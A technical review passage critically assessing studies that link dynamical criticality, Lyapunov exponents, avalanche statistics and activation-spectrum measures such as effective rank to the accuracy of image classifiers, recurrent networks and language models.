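Vock and Meisel fitted 15 mixed-effects models, one for each combination of four predictors, to separate the effects of dynamics from those of size. These regressions give each architecture family its own baseline accuracy.

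| Predictors | Variance in accuracy that they explain |
|---|---|
| Size only (number of parameters, number of modules, or both) | 7–20% |
| Dynamics only (Σ, λ, or both) | 32–50% |
| All four | just over 60% |

Dynamics clearly predicted accuracy better than size did here. But with the family baselines included, the models explained more than 87% of the variance, so the baselines must have contributed about 80 percentage points in the model whose predictors explained only 7%. A network's family predicts its accuracy better than either measure of criticality does.

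### Depth, year and image size

The exponent λ depends on depth by definition. If the largest gain is 1,000, λ is 0.35 for a 20-layer network and 0.035 for a 200-layer network, so the deeper network looks ten times closer to critical even though both have the same overall sensitivity. Networks became deeper over the decade, and deeper networks tend to be more accurate.

Depth also affects λ in a second way. The critical condition χ₁ = 1 concerns the average stretching of small differences, while λ uses the direction that stretches most. A stack of very wide random layers with no activation function and weights of variance 1/N is exactly critical, because small differences keep their size on average, but some directions still grow. Random matrix theory gives the network's largest gain over L layers as √((L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L).

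| Layers | λ if the largest gain is 1,000 | Largest gain of the critical random network | Its λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.43 | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 7.5 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 11.7 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 23.3 | 0.016 |

A positive λ therefore does not by itself show that a network is supercritical. Even if every network were exactly critical, deeper ones would appear closer to the critical point.

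Vock and Meisel answer the objection about depth by using the gain Λ itself, without dividing by L, and it was also lower in more accurate networks. This is a good answer because the last two columns show that Λ at the critical point rises with depth, so depth alone would have produced the opposite correlation. The ratio σ, which isn't divided by depth either, explained at least 32% of the variance on its own.

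The comparison between dynamics and size in the mixed models is less convincing. If every network had the same gain, λ would be a constant divided by L. It would then depend only on depth, but nonlinearly, so a linear term in L couldn't reproduce it. Accuracy also tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of parameters rather than with the number itself. A fairer comparison would use the logarithms of the size measures and replace λ with Λ.

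The models also omit publication year. If accuracy and λ were related only because both changed over time, their correlation would be roughly 0.72 × (−0.46), or −0.33. Vock and Meisel describe the actual correlations as strong, so the shared trend is probably not the whole explanation. Adding year as a fifth predictor would show how much of the relationship between accuracy and λ remains.

Image size changed over those years. The EfficientNet family, for example, takes larger images in its bigger and more accurate versions. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels, so the same visible change becomes twice as large when measured as a distance between inputs. A network that responds to this change just as strongly then has half the gain. If each classifier received images of the size it was built for, larger images may explain some of the fall in Λ.

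### Two training recipes for one architecture

The strongest evidence in the survey comes from comparing networks with the same architecture. Torchvision offers two sets of trained weights for many of its models, one from the original training recipe and one from an improved recipe introduced in October 2021. Both networks in a pair have the same depth, parameter count and family.

The new recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points. The reported p-value, 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, is what a signed-rank test gives when all 28 pairs improve. Over the same pairs, Σ fell by a median of 0.10 and Λ by a median of 0.27. Both shifts were statistically significant but varied widely. The middle half of the changes in Λ spanned 17.7, about 66 times the median change. If lower gain caused the improvement, the networks whose gain fell most should usually have improved most. A researcher could check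 this with the same pairs.

A training recipe changes many things at once, some of which directly affect the output. Recipes from this period often include label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 90% instead of 100%. With 1,000 classes, the loss is then lowest when the correct class scores about 9.1 points higher than the others. Without smoothing, a bigger lead always lowers the loss, so the scores can keep growing. Smaller scores mean a smaller σ and usually a smaller Λ, even if the earlier layers are unchanged.

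This points to a more basic problem with both measures, which is that rescaling a classifier's last layer changes them without changing its accuracy. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so dividing all the scores by 3 doesn't change any answer. But it does divide σ and Λ by 3, so a classifier with σ = 3 would end up with σ = 1.

Supporters can rightly reply that nobody did this to the 80 networks and that training sets the scale of the scores for a reason, but that scale mainly reflects how confident the network should be. The survey may therefore have found that accurate networks give less extreme scores, not that they pass signals through their layers in a more balanced way. Rescaling every network's scores to the same average size before calculating σ and Λ would help distinguish these possibilities. A more direct test, which Vock and Meisel also attempted, is to change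 λ during training and measure accuracy afterwards.

### Small recurrent networks reading film reviews

Ren and Feng studied a single task and varied the size of the network. They used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network in which each unit has a memory cell. At every token, the cell's content becomes

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·c̃_t

where c̃_t is the new content, and f_t and i_t are gates between 0 and 1 that control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. The unit's activation is a gated version of c_t.

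Ren and Feng trained networks of nine sizes, from 8 to 128 units, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They trained each size from 28 random starting points and excluded up to four networks per size because of numerical failures or because all the units flipped back and forth in step.

Avalanche sizes followed a power law with a cutoff only in the networks with 8 units. In networks with 16 or more units, they deviated from it both early in training and when the networks performed best. Ren and Feng estimated the branching parameter m by multistep regression and found that it was close to 0.9 in the smallest networks and lower in larger ones. They conclude that small networks approach criticality while large ones stay subcritical.

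This is poor evidence that criticality improves performance, because most networks reached about 87% accuracy regardless of size. Ren and Feng put more weight on the finding that, in small networks, m rose during training and peaked around the point where the loss on unseen reviews was lowest. But many properties of a network change as it learns, and the larger networks learned the task equally well with a lower m.

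An m of 0.9 is also not very close to critical, since it corresponds to a memory of only about ten tokens in a 500-token review.

The avalanches are weaker evidence than the estimates of m. Ren and Feng acknowledge that the size exponent changed substantially with the threshold, whereas a critical branching process should have an exponent of 3/2 at any threshold. The number of units also affects when avalanches end, because an avalanche ends only when all units are silent. At the threshold they used for the larger networks, 1.5 standard deviations, 128 independent units would almost never all be silent at once, though correlated units would be silent together more often.

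To avoid using the threshold, Ren and Feng also added up how far all units were from their means and estimated m from this total. The trend with size was the same, so it doesn't depend on how they defined an event.

It is less clear that m measures branching. In an LSTM with no connections between its units and every forget gate f fixed at 0.9, each cell keeps 90% of its content from one token to the next, so its correlation with its own past decays as 0.9^k over k tokens. Multistep regression would give an m of about 0.9, although no unit activates another. Cutting the connections between units in a trained network and estimating m again would show how much of m comes from activity spreading between units.

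### A mixture of subcritical reviews

Ren and Feng found that correlations in the trained networks lasted much longer than ten tokens and decayed roughly as k^(−η)·e^(−k/k_c), a power law in the lag k with a cutoff at k_c. A single branching process with m = 0.9 can't explain this slow decay. They propose that each review has its own branching parameter, always below 1, and that the slow decay comes from averaging over reviews.

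If half the reviews have m = 0.6 and half have m = 0.98, the average correlation is 0.79 at a lag of one token, 0.41 at ten and 0.18 at fifty. For a single process with m = 0.79, the correlation would be only 0.09 at ten tokens.

The same mixture would give avalanche sizes an exponent of 3/2 + η. Ren and Feng therefore attribute the power law to pooling over reviews, as with the mixtures of exponentials discussed among the null models. On this account, the network isn't at a critical point while it processes any single review. They still call the behaviour critical-like because the largest values of m in the mixture approach 1 in the smallest networks.

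The avalanche exponent is a better test of this explanation than the long correlations, which don't test it because Ren and Feng derived the distribution of m from them. For the smallest networks, their analysis of the activity's frequency spectrum implies an η of about 0.2, so the exponent should be about 1.7. The measured exponent changed with the threshold, so the explanation can fit it at every threshold only if η changes too.

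### Padding, word order and untrained networks

Ren and Feng cut or padded every review to 500 tokens, and most reviews in this collection are shorter than that. Padding repeats one meaningless token, so the network's activity probably settles at a different level during padding than during text. Such a difference creates correlations across many tokens by itself. If activity had no memory, half the tokens were padding, and the difference in level accounted for half the variance, the correlation would be about 0.50 at a lag of one token and 0.48 at ten, and multistep regression would give an m of 0.996.

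Reviews also differ in how much padding they need, so some of the variation in m between reviews could come from differences in their length. Ren and Feng discard the first part of each sequence to let the network settle, but they report no analysis without padding. Networks of every size received the same padded reviews, so padding alone doesn't explain why m fell as networks got larger, though it could explain why the correlations lasted so long.

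They report no test with shuffled text either, so it is unclear how much of the memory comes from word order rather than from the network.

Ren and Feng partly controlled for training by comparing each network with itself early in training, when correlations died out within a few tokens and the avalanche sizes of the smallest networks decayed exponentially. The power law therefore depends partly on learning, not only on the architecture and the reviews. An untrained network would be a cleaner baseline, especially since Ghavasieh and colleagues found power-law avalanches in deep feedforward networks with random weights.

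### Self-attention in a loop

Most language models today use the transformer architecture, in which self-attention lets each token take in information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied simplified models that apply one self-attention layer repeatedly. The Lyapunov exponent suits these models better than it suits image classifiers, because every step uses the same weights. Tomihari and Karakida calculated all the exponents over 16 steps, so depth is not a confound.

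The main task was Sudoku. The models were trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits and tested on harder ones with 17 to 34. Tomihari and Karakida varied the step size, the input scale and the size of some weights, and plotted accuracy against the exponent. Only models with an exponent near zero were accurate, and the best had a maximum exponent of about 0.1. At that rate, a small difference grows about fivefold over 16 steps.

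All the accurate models also used normalisation, which rescales each token's activation vector to a standard length after every step. Normalisation limits how much the layer can stretch a small change, even when the layer is untrained, as Tomihari and Karakida show. An exponent near zero may therefore mean only that a model uses normalisation.

The models compared also had very different amounts of training. Those without normalisation were too unstable to train fully, so their training stopped after one pass through the data. The models with symmetric weights also trained for one pass, while the normalised models trained for 100. Low accuracy after a single pass is weak evidence of which exponent is best.

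Tomihari and Karakida interpret the value of 0.1 as slightly chaotic. Over 16 steps, however, the critical random network in the table above has an exponent of 0.12, and the same formula holds when every step uses the same random matrix. An exactly critical system could therefore give a value of about 0.1 over so few steps. The value also comes from a single randomly chosen puzzle. Better evidence for chaos comes from a longer run, in which they let one model settle for 128 steps, disturbed it slightly and followed it for thousands more. The gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs grew exponentially, but this describes the model far beyond the 16 steps it was trained for.

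A few comparisons among normalised models are more informative. Attention heads are parallel units that each compute their own weighting of tokens. Models with eight heads did best, and those with one or two did poorly. The average exponent rose along with accuracy, and a penalty that pushed the weights towards symmetry lowered both. These results favour dynamics with a higher exponent over strongly convergent ones, but they don't show that accuracy peaks at an exponent of zero. The number of heads and the penalty also affect what the layer can compute.

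Tomihari and Karakida also trained a looped model with 96 million parameters on a small language dataset. Its maximum exponent was 0.196, which means 23-fold growth over 16 steps. It predicted unseen text almost as well as GPT-2, an ordinary transformer from 2019, trained on the same dataset. Tomihari and Karakida don't report an exponent for GPT-2, so the comparison can't show whether exponents are related to language performance.

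### Standard language models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of avalanches or branching in a standard large language model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) condenses about 200 papers into a table of dynamical concepts. Its entries on criticality cover random initialisation, the step size during training and the temperature setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, but not avalanches. Ren and Feng suggest applying their method to transformers next.

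Gokden (2026) claims in *PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* that models can be ranked by reasoning ability without any benchmark, using a number computed from their internals. His models have about 110 million parameters and an unusual architecture that computes an extra set of internal tables as part of attention. The number, which he calls an "order parameter", is the relative difference between these tables from one run to another. Models with a value near zero scored better.

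This order parameter is not a branching parameter or an avalanche statistic. It may also do little more than separate working models from broken ones, since Gokden describes models of this type that fail to reason as producing random sequences of tokens. It could not rank ordinary language models either. By Gokden's account, a standard transformer has a fixed identity matrix where his models learn the last of these tables, so its order parameter would be exactly zero even if all its weights were random.

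Two other studies measured how small changes spread in standard models, but neither compared models by accuracy. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) slightly altered the numerical representation of a prompt and had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer both versions, always choosing the most likely token. In about 90% of pairs, the two answers began identically, then differed at one token and quickly diverged.

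Jaca and colleagues could not estimate a reliable Lyapunov exponent because the gap grew in jumps. They still place the model near the edge of chaos, which goes further than the evidence. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, always choosing the top one turns a tiny difference into a large one, whether the layers amplify small changes or shrink them.

They also found that small changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank towards the end. A single exponent for the whole network would average over these stages. If a change grew tenfold and later shrank tenfold, the average growth rate would be zero, although neither stage was critical.

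Farid measured individual layers in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. As training went on, each layer stretched small changes in its input more, but the directions that consecutive layers stretched most became less aligned. Stretching can therefore increase more in individual layers than in the whole network. For example, if one layer stretches only the first of two directions tenfold and the next layer stretches only the second tenfold, the product of their largest gains is 100, but no change grows more than tenfold across both layers.

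Pythia would also be a good place to start a survey of language models. Its models vary in size but were all trained on the same text in the same order, so publication year, training data and architecture family would not confound the comparison as they do among the 80 image classifiers.

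## Surveys of trained networks: spectra and dimension of activations

Researchers have already surveyed Pythia and other standard language models with an aggregate measure other than avalanche statistics. They record a model's activations on many texts and measure how many independent directions those activations vary in.

### Four ways to count directions

Suppose we record the activations of N units while a network processes S inputs, and subtract each unit's mean. Each input is then a point in an N-dimensional space, and the inputs together form a cloud. If X is the table of these mean-subtracted activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, the covariance matrix is XᵀX/S. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions through the cloud, and its eigenvalues v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, together called the covariance spectrum, are the variances along those directions.

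The decay exponent α describes how quickly the variances fall, if they follow a power law v_i ∝ i^(−α). Two other measures use each direction's share of the total variance, p_i = v_i/Σv:

participation ratio = (Σv_i)²/Σv_i² = 1/Σp_i²

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i·ln p_i)

If D directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both measures equal D. Otherwise the participation ratio is lower, because squaring the shares gives the largest ones more weight. The gap can be wide, as these values for 4,096 directions show:

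| α | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 3,100 |
| 1 | 48 | 430 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 110 |

Intrinsic dimension is a local measure of how many coordinates are needed to specify a position within the cloud of points. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although its participation ratio may be large. A popular estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as its radius to the power d, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability x^(−d). For S points, this gives the estimate d = S/Σ ln(r₂/r₁). Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, found that TwoNN gave values far too high on noisy synthetic data, because noise scatters the points in every direction at very short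 distances.

### The spectrum of mouse visual cortex

Interest in the exponent α grew after a 2019 study of mouse visual cortex by Stringer and colleagues. In each of seven recordings of about 10,000 neurons, they showed about 2,800 natural images twice and compared the two presentations to separate the response to the image from noise that differed between trials. The variances fell roughly as a power law with α close to 1, and according to the review *The fractal brain*, this did not necessarily depend on the spatial statistics of the images.

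Stringer and colleagues explained this value as a compromise between efficiency and smoothness. A flat spectrum is efficient because the neurons then duplicate little of each other's information. But if the variances fall too slowly, fine details dominate the response, and nearly identical images evoke very different activity.

Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, use a simple case in which neurons respond to a single angle θ. The i-th pair of directions follows cos iθ and sin iθ, with variance i^(−α). A wave with i cycles changes i times as fast when the angle changes, so the squared sensitivity of the whole population is

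Σ i²·i^(−α) = Σ i^(2−α)

At α = 4 this sum never exceeds 1.65, however many directions there are. At α = 3 it grows without limit, reaching 7.5 for 1,000 directions and 14.4 for a million. A smooth response therefore needs an α above 3. For a stimulus with D dimensions the limit is 1 + 2/D, which approaches 1 for natural images because they have many dimensions. Stringer and colleagues interpreted an α near 1 as the most efficient code that is still smooth. They call this exponent critical, but it marks a limit on smoothness, and their argument doesn't involve a transition between phases of activity.

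Tatsukawa and Teramae dispute that a code gets worse when its exponent is below this limit. In their model, information about the stimulus falls above the limit but stays constant below it, because a decoder can discard the fine details and use the slow waves. The limiting exponent becomes the best one only when they add a penalty for the energy that activity uses. Almost any small penalty would therefore give this result, so we can infer little from it about the brain's actual energy budget.

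Whether the exponent is at the limit is also disputed. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, simulated data with a known spectrum and found that the original method underestimated α. They reanalysed the original recordings with a method that estimates the averages of the variances, their squares and higher powers, then fits a spectrum to those averages. A single power law fitted poorly, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten directions and about 1.2 for the rest, so the code was smooth but not at the limit.

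Those ten directions held about 30% of the variance. Because their variances were similar, the participation ratio was 1.68 times higher than for a power law with α = 1. But the later variances fell faster, so it took only 357 directions to reach 75% of the variance, compared with 902 for the power law. The recordings therefore have a higher dimension than the power law by the first measure and a lower one by the second. The final version of the paper, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested.

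Other recordings don't settle the question. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons and with the original method. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in human brain scans, but each measurement pools many neurons.

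The smoothness limit doesn't apply directly to artificial networks. It holds as the number of units goes to infinity, and a finite network with smooth activation functions is differentiable whatever its α. A language model's inputs are also separate tokens, with no small steps between them. An α near 1 in such a model would therefore not show that its code is optimal.

### From image encoders to language models

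Machine-learning researchers first used these measures to judge image encoders trained without labels. In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues proposed α-ReQ, which is based on the decay exponent, and in 2023, Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe, which is based on effective rank. These scores can help researchers choose between encoders without training a classifier on each one. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* found that image networks with a higher effective dimension predicted brain activity better, though not in the primary visual cortex of monkeys.

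In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed both measures through the training of Pythia and OLMo-2, another family of models with public checkpoints. They recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of 15,000 web texts. The effective rank collapsed early in training, then grew two- to threefold while the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. It then fell while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply. The spectrum therefore showed changes that were not visible in the training loss, which fell almost steadily throughout.

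Li and colleagues also compared both measures with accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test:

| Model | Correlation of accuracy with α | Correlation of accuracy with effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.81 | −0.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.67 | −0.71 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.69 | −0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.84 | −0.89 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.54 | −0.62 |

These correlations are strong, but a model's ability can't be inferred from its effective rank alone. SciQ accuracy improved both while the rank was growing and while it was falling, so the sign of the correlation depends on the stage of training. A model also passes through the same effective rank once as the rank grows and again as it falls, and it is more accurate the second time. The small p-values that Li and colleagues report are also hard to interpret, because neighbouring checkpoints of one model are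 not independent samples.

A further experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the directions with the most variance need not matter most for a task. Removing the top ten directions from Pythia-1B's activations changed SciQ accuracy from 83.8% to 84.9%, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, about the level of guessing among four answers. For OLMo-2-7B, accuracy was 96.6% after removal and 15.5% with only the top ten. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should use measures of the full spectrum, such as effective rank. But effective rank also weights directions by their variance, so it may give little weight to the directions that matter for this task.

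The proposed explanation for the growth and later fall in rank comes from a simplified linear model. Gradient descent first separates the common tokens, then fits the rare ones into directions that are already large, because those grow fastest. The fall disappeared when all tokens were equally common, or when the model had about as many dimensions as tokens. The changes in rank may therefore reflect the statistics of text and the width of the model as much as any particular ability.

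Li and colleagues then followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three stages of training after pretraining. Effective rank rose during training on example answers, rose again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model was more likely after reinforcement learning than before it to find a correct solution in 16 attempts, but less likely in 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower rank could reflect less varied answers, but they call their findings "primarily correlational". Testing the link would require changing the rank without changing the reward.

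### Similar spectra, different abilities

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, and varied the amount of training text, batch size, learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last layer's activations into a score for each token.

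Better models usually had a higher rank, but there were many exceptions, and the worst models did not have the lowest rank. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the rank varied from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Among those with 4 million parameters, it varied from 10% to 80%. Larger batches raised the rank without reliably improving performance, and weaker weight decay lowered it with inconsistent effects on performance.

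Kulkarni and colleagues covered activations more briefly, but those results are a clearer case of models with similar spectra but different abilities. The effective rank of the last layer's activations varied little between training settings and did not account for their differences in performance. It also correlated little with the rank of the unembedding matrix, although the activations and the unembedding matrix have the same spectrum in Li and colleagues' linear model. The trained models were small, so the findings may not hold for much larger ones.

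A spectrum can't determine what a model can do, because it doesn't depend on which input produced which activations. Suppose we randomly reassigned the activations for 10,000 questions, so that each question received the activations of another. The cloud of points would be the same, and so would α, effective rank, participation ratio and intrinsic dimension, but the model would no longer answer the questions correctly.

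### Layers and very large activations

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured the spectrum of activations at every layer, using the tokens within each prompt. Their measure was matrix entropy, which is the logarithm of effective rank when calculated without subtracting the mean activation. In Pythia, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. It stayed high throughout BERT, which reads text in both directions, and changed little across Mamba, which processes text recurrently.

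They also used each layer's activations for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In all three architectures, a middle layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. BERT's middle layers did well without a drop in entropy, so the drop isn't necessary for good middle layers. Within one Pythia model, entropy and the other measures were all strongly related to task performance. The relationship was particularly strong for measures of how far activations change when someone alters a few characters, and of how sharply they turn from token to token. But this comparison has only one point per layer, and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth will tend to be related.

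Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop in entropy to a single token. In the middle layers of many language models, the first token's activation vector grows hundreds or thousands of times longer. If M is its squared length and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all other tokens' vectors, a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length.

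If a prompt has 1,000 tokens whose activation vectors are all perpendicular and of length 1, the participation ratio is 1,000. If the first vector instead has length 100, it accounts for 91% of the total squared length and the participation ratio falls to 1.2, although the other 999 vectors are unchanged.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that, across the models they studied, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy. In Llama 3 8B, they kept that length from growing by removing one component's contribution to the first token, and entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This is good evidence that the first token causes most of the drop, but weaker evidence about how the model handles the rest of the text, because the intervention also stopped attention heads from focusing on the first token. Leaving that token out of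 the entropy calculation would be a simpler check, since it would not alter the model.

A single unit can have a similar effect. If 4,095 independent units have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 4,096, the participation ratio is 4 and the effective rank is 128. Four directions of equal variance would also give a participation ratio of 4. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* likewise points out that groups of neurons can have the same participation ratio but differently shaped spectra.

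Normalisation removes these outliers, but it changes what the statistic measures. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation would raise the participation ratio in the last example to 4,096, but a unit that hardly varies would then count as much as any other. Rescaling each token to the same length would restore the value of 1,000 in the earlier example. Many language models apply a similar rescaling before each attention step, so measurements taken just before and just after it can differ greatly.

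Comparing different sets of activations can reverse the pattern across layers. Chun and colleagues compared the activations of the last token in different sentences of the same language, using a Llama 3 model with 4,096 units per layer. The participation ratio rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had compared tokens within a prompt, also in a Llama 3 model, and found almost one-dimensional activations in the middle layers. The two results are compatible because only the second calculation includes the first token, whose activation vector is very long.

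The input text also affects entropy. Skean and colleagues found that repeated tokens lowered entropy in Pythia's middle layers, while random tokens raised it in the early layers. High entropy can therefore come from meaningless input.

### Too few samples

Even without outliers, a small sample makes the participation ratio too low. Consider N independent units with equal variance, so the true participation ratio is N. In a sample of S inputs, any two units will have a small correlation by chance, with an average square of 1/S. The sum of the squared variances, Σv_i², equals the sum of all squared entries in the covariance matrix. With a variance of 1 per unit, this is about N from the diagonal and N²/S from the chance correlations, so

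estimated participation ratio ≈ N²/(N + N²/S) = N·S/(N + S)

Chun and colleagues give a more general rule, in which the reciprocal of the estimate is the sum of the reciprocals of the true dimension, the number of inputs and the number of recorded units. The last term drops out when a researcher records every unit and wants the dimension of that particular layer. For 4,096 units, the formula gives:

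| Samples | Estimated participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 819 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 40,960 | 3,724 |
| 409,600 | 4,055 |

The error also shrinks the measured differences between models. With 1,024 samples, true participation ratios of 4,096 and 1,000 would appear as about 819 and 506, so a fourfold difference would look like a 1.6-fold one. A true participation ratio of 20 would hardly change.

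Tokens from the same passage make the problem worse because they are not independent. In the extreme case where activations were identical within each run of 16 tokens, 1,024 tokens would contain only 64 different points, and the estimated dimension for the 4,096 units would be about 63. Sampling one token from each of many documents avoids most of this dependence.

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out products in which the same sample appears twice, because its chance fluctuations would otherwise be multiplied by themselves. When they reduced the number of sentences used for the Llama 3 activations, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant while the usual one fell. With a tenth of the 483 sentences per language, the usual estimate was much too low at every layer but still showed the overall rise and fall across layers. It can therefore be good enough for comparing layers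 on the same inputs.

Noise can instead inflate the estimate. Some researchers average a token's activations over many contexts and measure the spectrum of these averages. The noise left in the averages adds a little variance in every direction. For example, if ten directions each have a variance of 1 and noise adds 0.01 to each of 1,000 directions, the participation ratio rises from 10 to 39. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the variance behind this error differed 700-fold between training runs with different random seeds. It also argues that better models have more of this variance, because their activations depend more on context. A better model could then seem to have more dimensions only because its averages are noisier. The paper's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and use only the variation that both halves share.

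### Which comparisons are safe

These measures are most useful for comparing checkpoints of one training run, because the width, vocabulary and training settings stay the same and a researcher can use the same texts, layer and number of samples each time. Many of the errors are then similar across checkpoints, although outliers and noise can still change during training. In Pythia-14M, for example, a sudden drop in the unembedding matrix's effective rank coincided with a rise in loss late in training. Such a drop is worth investigating but does not establish a problem, since Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a similar model whose rank fell gradually to a low level without any rise in loss.

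A low rank can also be a sign of a weakness that the loss does not reveal. Kulkarni and colleagues found that some of their smallest models performed well despite an extremely low rank, but got much worse after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits.

Comparisons between model families are much less reliable. Effective rank can't exceed the number of units, so wider models have a higher ceiling. Dividing by the width doesn't fully solve this, because a fixed number of samples underestimates dimension more when the true dimension is high. Models with different vocabularies also split the same text into different tokens, and the first token's activation grows at different layers in different models. Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing only models with matched training settings, and always alongside tests on actual tasks. Because results vary between seeds, such comparisons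 should also include several training runs of each model.

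## Training experiments: what happens to performance when the dynamics are changed

Vock and Meisel's 2025 survey of 80 classifiers did not settle whether accuracy peaks at a Lyapunov exponent (λ) of zero. In the same paper, they trained their own networks and controlled λ during training, which improved accuracy. In a second paper, from August 2026, they held a network near λ = 0 by another method, and accuracy fell.

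### A penalty on the Lyapunov exponent

In ordinary training, gradient descent lowers a loss called cross-entropy, L_CE, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Vock and Meisel added a second term:

L = L_CE + α·(λ_t − λ)²

Here λ_t is the target exponent, and α sets how strongly deviations from it are penalised. They trained a tanh network with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 500 units, to recognise MNIST handwritten digits, starting from four common initialisations. Without the penalty, λ was positive in every case. Adding the penalty kept λ near zero and significantly raised test accuracy for all four initialisations.

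They then tried targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, with penalty strengths from 0.01 to 500. Accuracy was highest near λ = 0, provided the penalty was not too strong. Unlike the survey, this experiment covers both sides of zero, and the researchers changed λ themselves. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty helps this network, but weaker evidence that it does so because of a critical point.

One problem is that the value of λ depends on the units of the input. Vock and Meisel scaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1. If they had used 0 to 1, which is also common, every difference between two images would have been half as large, and a network that gave exactly the same answers would have had twice the gain. With three steps from input to output, its λ would be higher by (ln 2)/3, or 0.23, which is more than the gap between neighbouring targets. Repeating the experiment with pixels from 0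 to 1 would test whether zero is special. If the best λ moved to about 0.23, the benefit would come from a particular sensitivity to changes in the image, not from λ being zero.

Mathematical analysis also suggests that the best gain depends on the data and the loss. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) analyse two classes whose points form round, bell-shaped clouds. The clouds have standard deviation s and centres a distance D apart, and r is an input's distance from the boundary halfway between them. Under cross-entropy, the ideal score is (D/s²)·r, a straight line. Under squared error, with targets of −1 and 1 for the two classes, the ideal score is tanh(D·r/(2s²)), which levels off away from the boundary.

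The gain is the slope of the score. With s = 1 and D = 4, the first classifier has a gain of 4 everywhere. The second has a gain of 2 at the boundary and 0.003 at the centre of each class. Both put the boundary in the same place and classify about 98% of inputs correctly, but for a typical input the first has a positive exponent and the second a negative one.

Panahi and colleagues also fine-tuned a classifier on two interlocking crescents of points, so that its hidden layers stretched differences mainly near the boundary. The pattern of exponents changed substantially, but accuracy barely did. Dynamics can therefore change without much effect on performance, at least on an easy task.

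### Continual learning and model collapse

Networks that learn one task after another often become worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Vock and Meisel studied it by training networks on a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each of which involved distinguishing two classes of ImageNet photographs. With ordinary training, accuracy fell over the sequence and λ rose well above zero. The penalty prevented much of the decline in accuracy and worked as well as continual backpropagation, an existing method that repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least useful units.

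When Vock and Meisel plotted accuracy against λ, the results of both methods fell on a single curve. They conclude that distance from criticality controls accuracy in both. The penalty has a causal effect, but another quantity that changes with λ could produce the same curve. Weight size is an obvious candidate, since large weights tend to raise λ and can also slow learning. Resetting units removes some large weights, and the penalty discourages them. Plotting accuracy against average weight size would show whether the results also fall on one curve.

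Other researchers have preserved plasticity without referring to criticality. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (2024) keeps the largest singular value of each layer near one. A layer's singular values are the factors by which its weights stretch differences in various directions, so this method resembles a penalty on λ applied layer by layer. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, instead attribute the loss of plasticity to the shape of the loss function. They found that before a network fails on a new task, most of the function's meaningful directions of curvature disappear, making gradient descent ineffective.

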